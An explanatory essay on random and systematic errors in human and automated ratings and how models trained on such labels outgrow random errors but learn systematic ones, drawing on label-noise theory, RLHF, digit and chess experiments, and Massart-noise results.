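# Random and Systematic Rater Error, and What Models Learn from Each

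## Random and systematic error in ratings: the basic terms

Much of machine learning depends on human judgments, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether an e-mail is spam, or which of two answers is better. Some of these judgments are wrong. Statisticians have long divided the errors in repeated measurements into random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, and systematic error, which recurs. The distinction matters in machine learning because a model trained on the judgments can learn something different from each kind of error.

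An item is the thing being judged, such as an image, a question, or a question together with a proposed answer. Its true label is the correct answer, whether or not any rater gives it. A rater supplies the label or score used in training. Raters are usually people, but a rater can also be another model or a program, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code and reports pass or fail. The label is what the rater records. The error rate of a set of labels is the share that differ from the true labels. The item error rate, written η(x), is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool mislabels item x. It can vary from item to item, so the overall error rate doesn't show how likely raters are to mislabel a given item.

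### From ratings to a trained model

A model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an item into a probability for each possible label. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain a large language model as a very large relative of logistic regression, the standard method that gives each feature of the input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Fitting the model means changing the parameters in many small steps to make the recorded labels more probable. This calculation does not use the true label, so when a rater has recorded a wrong answer, fitting moves the model towards it.

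Ratings of a chatbot's answers usually take a longer route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out in steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Raters typically see two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. The reward model r gives every answer a score, and the fitting rests on a formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states as

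P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 2 into about 88%. The scores are the numbers that best reproduce the raters' choices.

The model that produces the answers is called the policy. It repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads most of these answers, so the reward model scores them in the raters' place. Lambert describes the resulting signal as "at best a proxy objective". A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check on tasks such as mathematics and code. That check then serves as the rater and can also make errors.

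### Bias and variance

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes official definitions for the science of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when the measurement is repeated. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and people generally assume that it averages zero. The two therefore differ in whether the error can be predicted. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a team at a shooting range whose five shots all land in one spot away from the bull's-eye. This error is systematic, because a spectator could predict where a sixth shot would land.

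For ratings, whether an error is random or systematic also depends on who is trying to predict it. A random error is a rater's mistake that nothing visible to the learner predicts. A systematic error depends on a property of the item or the answer, so it recurs and a learner can learn to predict it. For example, if a faulty screen blurs some images for the rater but the model is trained on the sharp originals, the rater's resulting mistakes are random for the model even though they have a cause.

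A small example shows how the two kinds of error add up. An essay deserves 6 points out of 10. One group of four raters gives it 3, 5, 7 and 9, and another gives it 7, 7, 9 and 9. In each group two raters miss by one point and two miss by three, so both groups have a mean squared error of (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5. The first group's average is 6, so its bias (its average error) is 0, and the whole 5 is variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their own mean. The second group's average is 8, so its bias is 2, its variance is 1, and its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5.

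The identity behind this,

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

always holds. Write each error as the bias plus a deviation from it, then square and average; the cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, talking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the equation "completely trivial" and yet extremely important, since people who worry about bias tend to forget the other term.

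If n raters err independently, averaging their ratings divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging a hundred raters like those in the first group reduces the expected squared error from 5 to 0.05, while averaging a hundred like those in the second reduces it only from 5 to 4.01.

The same identity holds for yes/no labels if yes is coded as 1 and no as 0. For an item whose true label is yes and whose error rate is η, the average label over the pool is 1 − η. The bias therefore has size η and the variance is η(1 − η), so the mean squared error is η² + η(1 − η) = η, the item error rate. Variance makes up most of this error when η is 10% (0.09 against 0.01 for squared bias), but squared bias makes up most of it when η is 70% (0.49 against 0.21 for variance).

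### Random with respect to what?

Whether an error counts as random depends on what one repeats: the same rater's judgment, the choice of rater, or the choice of item. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error that rater i makes on item j on occasion t as a sum,

error = β(item j) + ρ(rater i) + σ(i, j, t),

where β stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the rater's stable tendencies and σ for passing circumstances such as fatigue. (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function above.)

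A slip of the mouse belongs entirely to the last term because it is random in all three senses: the same rater would probably click correctly on a second try, a colleague would be unlikely to slip on the same item, and a slip is no more likely on the next item than on this one. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is on one occasion and rejects it on another.

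A harsh rater's error is harder to classify. She would deduct the same point if asked again, so to anyone who has only her scores the error is systematic. In a pool with lenient colleagues, much of it averages out, but not all, because a pool may be harsh overall and many items get only one rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, measured rater severity in the scores that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries for an early OpenAI study of RLHF. They fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the quality of a summary and the severity of its rater. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. On raw averages, the best summarising model was T5, trained on human-written summaries. After the adjustment, which also allowed for raters who favour the middle of the scale, two models trained with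 human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written reference summaries. The paper offers this as a proof of concept on a small sample, so the new ranking is provisional, but the raw ranking clearly depended on which raters had scored which summaries.

Kahneman and his co-authors would class the harsh rater as noise, because they write about organisations that want their judges or underwriters to judge similar cases alike. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises their categories: level noise (some judges sentence more severely than others), pattern noise (people differ in how they respond to particular cases) and occasion noise (a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days). A severe judge adds variance to the court system, but her severity is a bias for the defendants who appear before her.

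Averaging ratings does not remove errors caused by a common misconception. Someone who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will probably mark that claim true each time they are asked, and if most raters believe it, the majority label will be wrong too. These errors may look random across a long and varied list of questions, because misconceptions lead raters to answer yes wrongly on some and no wrongly on others, and the two kinds of error may even balance. A model that takes the question text as input can still learn which questions tend to get which error.

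Systematic error is not always worse than random error. Fang and colleagues simulated a study that relates students' performance to scores for how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. Adding one point to every specificity score left the estimated slope at 0.49, the same as with error-free scores, whereas random error in the scores shrank it to 0.29. This shrinkage does not carry over directly to model training, because the simulated errors were in the predictor, while a rater's errors are in the outcome that the model learns to predict. But a constant shift is harmless for comparisons in training too. A rater who docks every answer one point still ranks any two answers correctly, and the point cancels out of the difference in the reward-model formula. Systematic error can cause problems when its size varies with the item or the answer, as it does for a rater who docks only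 short answers.

### Three classes of label noise

Machine-learning researchers usually call wrong labels "label noise", whether the errors are random or systematic. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) sets out the standard classification, which sorts errors by what their probability depends on. Frénay and Verleysen adapted it from the statistics of missing data.

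In the simplest class, "noisy completely at random", the probability that a label is wrong is the same for every item, and if there are more than two possible labels, each wrong label is equally likely. In "noisy at random", the probability depends on the true class. Frénay and Verleysen's example is a medical study in which doctors confirm the sick patients by biopsy but use a weaker test on the healthy comparison group, because a biopsy would be too invasive. Labels in the comparison group are therefore wrong more often. A table giving the probability of each recorded label for each true class completely describes this kind of noise.

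In the third and most general class, "noisy not at random", the probability of error depends on the item's features as well as its class. Errors cluster near the boundary between two classes, or among rare items that raters have seldom seen. No short table can describe this pattern. Frénay and Verleysen warn that the overall error rate can be almost zero even when errors are concentrated in certain regions. They recommend working with the error probability at each point, which is η(x) for an item with a single true label.

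The names are slightly misleading because labels that are "noisy at random" already err in a predictable direction. In terms of random and systematic error, only the first class is fully random. The scheme also has no variable for the rater. Frénay and Verleysen assume that errors occur independently of one another, so the scheme can represent a misconception shared by a whole pool of raters only as a high error probability on the affected items. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) considered it an open question which class describes real data, partly because the wrong labels had been identified in few datasets. Most experiments added errors artificially.

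### Error and legitimate disagreement

These definitions all assume a true label, which some questions lack. When two raters disagree about whether a remark is offensive, or which of two poems is better, neither is necessarily mistaken. Researchers in natural language processing call this human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and attributes variation to real ambiguity or subjectivity. The paper cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two public preference datasets, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

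Random and systematic error are hard to tell apart even with good data. Chew and colleagues reanalysed 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators had also written down their reasons, and two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied far more between items than between annotators. When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected as their own mistake, errors varied widely between annotators and hardly at all between items. They conclude that this task is better described as having several coherent readings than as having one true answer plus noise.

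That is suggestive, but it covers four people and one task, and the researchers point out that annotators may agree because they share a crude shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences have in common. A person with a stable misconception will also stand by her label two months later, so consistency doesn't establish that a reading is legitimate. Establishing that requires an outside standard, such as a proof, a measurement or a program that runs. Where such a standard exists, a question has a true label in the sense used here, even if every rater misses it.

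### Two label sets with the same error rate

Take 1,000 yes/no questions, each with a definite true label, and two sets of labels for them.

In set A, every label has an 18% chance of being wrong, whatever the question.

In set B, 80% of the questions are easy and raters get 5% of them wrong. The other 20% are hard, and raters get 70% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 70% = 4% + 14% = 18%.

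Each set therefore contains about 180 wrong labels. In set A, roughly 144 of them are on the 800 easy questions and 36 on the 200 hard ones. In set B, roughly 40 are on the easy questions and 140 on the hard ones. Suppose also that a learner can tell hard questions from easy ones by their wording or subject. Set A is then noisy completely at random, and set B belongs to Frénay and Verleysen's most general class.

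Checking a large sample of either set against an answer key would show the same 82% accuracy, so that number alone gives a buyer no reason to prefer one set to the other. Yet a model can be far more accurate when trained on set A than when trained the same way on set B. The sets contain equally many wrong labels, so the difference must come from which items are mislabeled.

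## Why models can outgrow random errors in their labels

In set A, every label has the same 18% chance of being wrong. A model trained on enough such labels can answer far more than 82% of the questions correctly.

### The best decision under random flips

Take a yes/no question and let p be the true chance that the answer is yes, given everything the model can see. If the input settles the answer, p is 1 or 0. If the input leaves some doubt, as a blurred scan might, p lies in between. Now suppose raters flip each label with the same probability η. A recorded yes can come about in two ways. Either the answer is yes and the rater left it alone, which has probability (1 − η)p, or the answer is no and the rater flipped it, which has probability η(1 − p). Adding the two gives

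observed chance of yes = η + (1 − 2η)p.

A model fitted to many of these labels will approach the observed chance, which usually differs from p. But as long as η is below one half, the observed chance rises with p and equals one half exactly when p does. So whenever yes is the more likely true answer, it is also the more likely recorded answer, and a model that always gives the more likely answer will make the same decisions as one fitted to perfect labels. In set A, raters record yes 82% of the time when the answer is yes and 18% of the time when it is no, so a cut-off at 50% separates the two cases perfectly.

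The noise does distort the model's probabilities. On set A, the model should assign 82% probability to answers that are certain. The noise affects a reward model in the same way. A score difference of 2 corresponds to people preferring one answer to another 88% of the time. Flipping 18% of the choices lowers the observed preference to about 74% and the fitted difference to about 1.1, though the better answer still scores higher.

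The model's error rate also depends on how it turns its probabilities into answers. If it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would get 18% of set A wrong, just as the raters did, because training copies the errors at their original frequency. The errors disappear only when the model always picks the most probable answer.

At η = 50%, the formula gives 50% whatever p is, so the labels contain no information. Above 50%, the wrong answer is more likely to be recorded than the right one.

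### What random errors cost in data

The noise doesn't change the decision rule, but the learner needs more examples to find it. Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of this kind of noise in learning theory. Angluin and Laird's running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, from travellers whose luggage has been searched. Occasionally a traveller is mislabelled because the search misses a smuggler's contraband or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

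Suppose the official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with the record in two situations: when the rule is wrong and the label is right, and when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

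The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule that makes mistakes disagrees with more of them, so the correct rule fits the labels best in a large enough sample. Noise reduces its lead, though. Against a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers, the lead is 10 percentage points with perfect labels, 6.4 points at 18% noise and 2 points at 40% noise.

Chance fluctuations in a sample shrink with the square root of its size, so detecting a lead one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many labels. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. Compared with perfect labels, that is about 2.4 times as many at 18% noise, 25 times at 40%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%. These multipliers are approximate, partly because a single disagreement is enough to eliminate a rule when the labels are perfect.

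The official doesn't need to know η in advance. Angluin and Laird show that the smallest rate of disagreement among the rules is a usable estimate of η if η is below one half. They also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule, although they give an efficient method for one important family of logical formulas.

This result depends heavily on the errors being random. Leslie Valiant had studied a harsher model in which an adversary controls a share of the examples and may choose and label them to do the most damage. According to Angluin and Laird, Kearns and Li proved that for a very wide range of problems, no learner can succeed once that share reaches the error rate the learner is willing to tolerate. An adversary who controls 5% of the examples can thus prevent a learner from reliably reaching 95% accuracy, however much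 data it collects. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random instead, the learner can still reach that accuracy, but it needs more data than it would with clean labels.

### Error rates that differ between classes

Raters often miss one kind of case more than the other. If they record a share a of true yeses as no and a share b of true noes as yes, the observed chance of yes is b + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the true chance. With a = 30% and b = 10%, this is 0.10 + 0.60p, which reaches one half at p = 2/3. A model trained on the raw labels would predict yes only when the true chance was above two thirds. With a = 60% and b = 10%, the observed chance never exceeds 40%, so the model would always predict no, even though the labels still contain information about the answer.

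Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give two ways to correct this. Both change the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. Write ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no) for the penalty that a prediction would get if the true label were yes or no. The first method replaces them with

- for a recorded yes: [(1 − b)ℓ(yes) − aℓ(no)] / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded no: [(1 − a)ℓ(no) − bℓ(yes)] / (1 − a − b).

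Suppose a = 30%, b = 10% and the model predicts yes, with a penalty of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The adjusted penalty is −0.5 if the recorded label is yes and about 1.17 if it is no. If the true answer is yes, raters record yes 70% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0. If the true answer is no, the average is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.17 = 1. Averaged over the raters' errors, each prediction therefore gets the same penalty as it would with the true label. The individual penalties vary more than before, so a reliable average takes more data, and this variation grows as a + b approaches 1.

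The second method weights the ordinary penalties. With the same error rates, mistakes on recorded yeses get a weight of 0.6 and mistakes on recorded noes get 0.4, because a recorded no is less trustworthy than a recorded yes. This moves the cut-off back to p = 1/2.

When a and b are equal, the weights are equal, so the second method reduces to ordinary training. Natarajan and colleagues tested this case on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. A standard classifier scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. Results varied more on six small benchmark datasets. On a heart disease dataset of 270 patients, the first method's accuracy fell from about 83% with 20% of the labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped. This is roughly what we would expect if 40% noise requires many times more data than the dataset has.

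Both corrections require the error rates, which can't be determined from the noisy labels alone. Suppose raters say yes to 70% of the questions of some type. The correct answer might always be yes, with raters wrong 30% of the time, or it might be yes 70% of the time, with raters never wrong. The recorded labels would look the same. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) shows formally that nobody can recover both the error rates and the true probabilities from noisy labels without some further assumption. Angluin and Laird avoided the problem by assuming that one rule on the list is exactly right, so any remaining disagreement must be noise.

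A common way to estimate error rates is to assume that some items certainly belong to a known class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, calls these items anchor points. If raters record no on 60 of 200 questions whose answer is certainly yes, then a is about 30%. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out data. When they deliberately gave their methods wrong error rates, accuracy mostly changed little.

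### Digits with mostly wrong labels

With more than two classes, a model can learn from labels that are wrong most of the time. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Who Said What* using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images after replacing some of the labels with a different digit chosen at random. They made the replacements once, before training, so the errors could not average out over repeated passes over the same image. The network misclassified 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

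When 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 20% of the images of a 7 are still labeled 7, while each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 9%. The right label is more than twice as common as any single wrong one, so a network that picks the most probable digit can find it. This advantage disappears when 90% of the labels are wrong, because all ten digits are then equally common. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rose catastrophically only when the labels were extremely unreliable.

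They also estimated how many perfect labels the bad ones were worth, using mutual information. This measures how much knowing the recorded label reduces uncertainty about the true one. A perfect digit label carries 2.3 units, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 bad labels should be worth about 1,150 perfect ones, and in practice about 1,000 perfect labels gave similar results. For yes/no labels, the same measure implies that noisy labels must be about 3 times as numerous as perfect ones at 18% noise and 34 times as numerous at 40%, somewhat above the 2.4 and 25 from the simpler formula.

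Experiments on label noise usually flip correct labels, which both adds errors and removes correct examples. To separate these effects, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one, when only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with about 10 from pure guessing. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with five random labels per correct one, the right class was among a network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time. The errors in these experiments were uniform, but results were similar when some wrong digits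 were more common than others, as long as the right digit was still slightly more common than any wrong one.

The minimum number of correct labels the networks needed rose with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23 times. If the total needed grows with the square of the dilution, as the argument about shrinking leads implies, it should rise by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21. The two figures are close, but the comparison rests on just two readings from a graph of one network's performance.

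Rolnick and colleagues also suggest that random label errors roughly cancel within each batch of training examples. A network updates its parameters after each batch, and each example pulls the parameters in some direction. Random labels pull in all directions, while correct labels pull the same way. If this explanation is right, larger batches should help, and in their experiments they did. When they simulated infinitely large batches, adding label noise no longer lowered accuracy.

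Real raters' errors are more complicated than this. In their main project, Guan and colleagues trained networks to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor grading it again later repeated the first grade 71% of the time. To measure the networks' errors, they used grades that three retina specialists had agreed on after discussion. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.8% of photographs. Training the network to predict each doctor's grade separately and then averaging the predictions reduced the error to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each predicted doctor reduced it to 20.6%. Knowing who gave each label therefore helped, which it would not have done if every doctor made the same uniform random errors.

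### Chess players and simulated experts

A language model samples its output, and a setting called temperature determines whether it copies the raters or chooses the most probable answer. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it has assigned to that option. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed how much this setting can matter. They trained networks of the kind used in language models on records of games from the chess site Lichess. The networks received only the text of the moves, never a board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Each move is in effect a label for the position in which a player chose it. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues then estimated each network's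 own rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at around 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. Both figures are far above the rating of the best player in the first network's training data. The advantage disappeared at ordinary temperatures, as the theory predicts. A network that reproduces the mixture of its players' moves gets the average of their results, so it cannot beat the best of them. At low temperature, the network plays the most popular move, which is in effect a vote among the players. If weak players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

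Most of the gain came in a few positions. Averaged over all positions, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. That makes sense for weak players, who may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move.

The third network did not play better than the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in that way. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This is suggestive, but another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play much above 1500 from move text alone, since the first two networks both levelled off near that rating. Zhang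 and colleagues present the effect as the removal of errors, and say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), extended the idea to language, with errors the researchers could control. They gave invented names to the people, places and things in a large network of facts, then created simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, such as the wrong country for a person. The experts wrote short paragraphs about their beliefs, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs. Because the names were invented, the model had not seen the facts before.

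With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

As with the harsh rater, each simulated expert's errors are random only across the pool, because Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's false beliefs independently. The number of experts therefore matters as well as the number of paragraphs. If three experts each know 20% of the facts, the chance that none of them knows a given fact is 51% (0.8³), and more paragraphs from the same three would not supply it. With 100 experts, about 20 will know the fact, and the other 80 will be spread over many wrong answers.

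Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. In a second experiment, the simulated experts had specialities and wrote more about facts they were likely to know. The model reached near-perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Errors cancelling out was no longer the only reason for the improvement, since experts who knew a fact also wrote about it more often. Whether this holds for human raters depends on how a project assigns questions, because raters who must label every item they are shown cannot keep to the subjects they know.

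### Memorised labels and early stopping

The calculations so far assume that the model pools evidence from many similar items, but a large network can also memorise each item's label. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (a different group from the chess researchers) showed that neural networks can fit training data even when the labels are random. A network that memorises set A will reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones.

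A very simple learner shows the difference between memorising labels and pooling them. Suppose it answers a new question by copying the label of the most similar question in set A, and suppose similar questions always have the same true answer. It will be wrong 18% of the time, however large the set becomes. If it instead takes a majority vote among the five most similar questions, it will be wrong only when at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens about 4% of the time. With 25 questions, the error rate falls to roughly 0.01%. More data helps only by supplying more questions similar enough to share an answer, and only if the learner uses them.

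Neural networks lie somewhere between these extremes. The network that Guan and colleagues trained on digits had only 32 units in its last hidden layer, so it probably had little room to memorise 50,000 labels one by one. But Rolnick and colleagues found that their larger networks generally tolerated random labels better than their smaller ones. Their experiments reused images with conflicting labels, which would make memorising harder, but the results were essentially the same when every label had its own image.

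The usual remedy is early stopping. During training, a network tends to learn patterns that many examples share before it fits isolated exceptions such as random errors. The developer therefore sets some labelled items aside, measures the model's accuracy on them as training proceeds, and keeps the version that scored best. Guan and colleagues chose their retina networks this way. They also used several techniques that discourage a network from fitting individual examples too closely, so their results do not show how much early stopping contributed by itself.

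The labels on the items set aside can be noisy too. If a model's true accuracy is A, its expected agreement with randomly flipped labels is η + (1 − 2η)A, by the same reasoning as before. At 18% noise, a version with 95% true accuracy would agree with about 79% of the labels, and one with 85% true accuracy would agree with about 72%. The scores understate accuracy, and it takes more items to tell two versions apart, but the better version still tends to score higher. This works only if the errors in the set-aside labels are random as well. If raters make the same predictable mistakes there as in the training data, a model that learns those mistakes will score higher, and early stopping will not remove the mistakes.

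## Errors that become more frequent on hard questions

In set B, raters mislabel 5% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. A model that can learn the right answers to the easy questions despite the mislabels may still learn the wrong answers to the hard ones, because those are the answers raters usually record.

### The one-half threshold

Suppose a yes/no question x has a definite true label and an item error rate η(x). If η(x) is below one half, the true label is more common, and a model that gives the most probable answer will get x right once it has seen enough similar questions. Within this range, a higher error rate only increases the number of labels the model needs, as with uniform flips. If η(x) is above one half, the wrong label is more common, and more data make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

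Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*. They assume that the model can represent any function of its input and that training finds the parameters with the lowest expected loss. With the usual classification loss, the model's output for each input then exactly matches the distribution of labels that raters give that input. If 70% of the labels on some type of question are wrong, the ideal model assigns 70% probability to the wrong answer.

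With more than two possible labels, the share of errors at which the true label stops being the most common depends on how the errors are spread. When raters label images of the ten digits and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong before this happens. If all the errors fall on one neighbouring class, the true label remains the most common only if raters choose it more than half the time.

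### Sets A and B in the limit

Suppose a learner can tell hard questions from easy ones. With enough data, its error rate on set A falls to 0%. On set B, it gets all 800 easy questions right and all 200 hard ones wrong, so its error rate is 20%, compared with 18% for the raters. The learner avoids the raters' 40 mistakes on the easy questions, but it also gets the 60 hard questions that they answered correctly wrong.

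The learner doesn't approach this limit steadily. Suppose again that it answers each question by majority vote among the labels of the most similar questions, and that these have the same true answer and difficulty as the question being answered.

| Similar questions pooled | Error on set A | Error on B, easy | Error on B, hard | Error on B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% | 70% | 18% |
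| 3 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 78% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 84% | 16.8% |
| 25 | about 0.01% | about 0% | 98% | 19.7% |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

On set B the overall error falls at first, because pooling quickly corrects the scattered mistakes on easy questions. It then rises, because the learner starts to miss hard questions it had been getting right by luck. Pooling three questions works better than pooling 25.

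A developer who checks the model against more labels from the same raters will probably not notice its errors on hard questions. In the limit, the model gives the most common label to every question, so it agrees with 95% of the recorded labels on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, or 90% overall. A model that always gave the true label would agree with only 82%. A developer who used this test to choose between the two would pick the first, which is wrong on a fifth of the questions.

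### Bounded noise and the cost of rates near one half

Learning theorists call errors Massart noise, or bounded noise, when their rates vary across items but never reach one half. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) defines it as noise in which each item has its own unknown flip rate between zero and a cap below one half. Uniform flips, as in Angluin and Laird's model, are the special case in which every item has the same rate. The easy questions in set B satisfy the condition with a cap of 5%, but no cap below one half works for the whole set.

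Under Massart noise, the correct rule still disagrees with fewer recorded labels than any other rule, and its rate of disagreement is the average of η(x). According to the same paper, a learner needs essentially as many examples as it would with perfect labels, provided the cap on η(x) is well below one half.

That proviso matters a good deal in practice. In a hypothetical set C, raters get 5% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 13%, lower than set A's 18%, and a learner with unlimited data would reach 0% error on both sets. But at a 45% error rate, the hard questions need about 100 times as many labels as they would with perfect labels, compared with 2.4 times for the questions in set A. A learner that pools 25 similar questions would still get about 31% of the hard questions in set C wrong. A buyer with a limited budget might well do better with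 set A, even though it contains more errors.

The computing time also grows. Much of the theory concerns halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and output yes if the total passes a cut-off. For these rules, *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a method whose running time is bounded by a power of 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the cap.

Uneven error rates can make learning computationally harder even when they mean fewer errors. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that until shortly before its publication, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error on halfspaces when each label's chance of being flipped was capped at 1%. A 2019 algorithm settled this by guaranteeing an error close to the cap, but the cap can be far above the average flip rate.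 If 1% of items have a flip rate of 40% and the rest have none, the average is 0.4%, but the algorithm guarantees only about 40% error. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) reports that no known algorithm did better in general, and *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) argues that doing better is probably intractable even when raters flip very few labels.

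These are worst-case results that allow any arrangement of items. The method for structured distributions works efficiently on a broad family of better-behaved arrangements. It even tolerates flip rates that approach one half for items very close to the boundary between yes and no, where one would expect raters to struggle.

### How human errors depend on the item

Rolnick and colleagues found that digit-recognition networks tolerated uneven label errors as long as the right digit stayed the most common label. It made little difference whether the most frequent wrong labels were digits easily confused with the right one. However, the error rates depended only on the digit, so a scrawled 7 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one.

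*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's labelling errors depend only on an image's true class. Paid crowd workers relabelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. The researchers then sorted the images of each true class into five groups by visual similarity. Workers mislabelled the five groups of deer, for example, in different ways, whereas errors that depended only on the class would have been much the same in every group. A statistical test comparing the pattern with artificial errors gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

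This dependence made the errors more harmful. A standard network trained on the original labels classified 92.9% of test images correctly. When Wei and colleagues trained it on one set of the workers' labels, its accuracy was 85.0%. When they replaced the workers' errors with artificial ones that confused each pair of classes at the same rate as the workers had, its accuracy was about 91%.

The size of the effect depends on the data and the training method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the standard network lost only 1.2 points more to human errors than to matched artificial ones. Divide-Mix, a method designed for noisy labels, did almost equally well with both kinds, and another such method did slightly better with the human errors on CIFAR-10. The result shows that robustness to artificial errors can be a poor guide to robustness to human ones, but it doesn't establish that human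 errors are always harder to overcome.

Some CIFAR-100 classes also pass the threshold. Workers gave images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the right one. Not all such labels are clear mistakes, because the images are only 32 pixels wide and some contain more than one of the listed things. For example, workers tended to choose "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which were officially labeled "flatfish".

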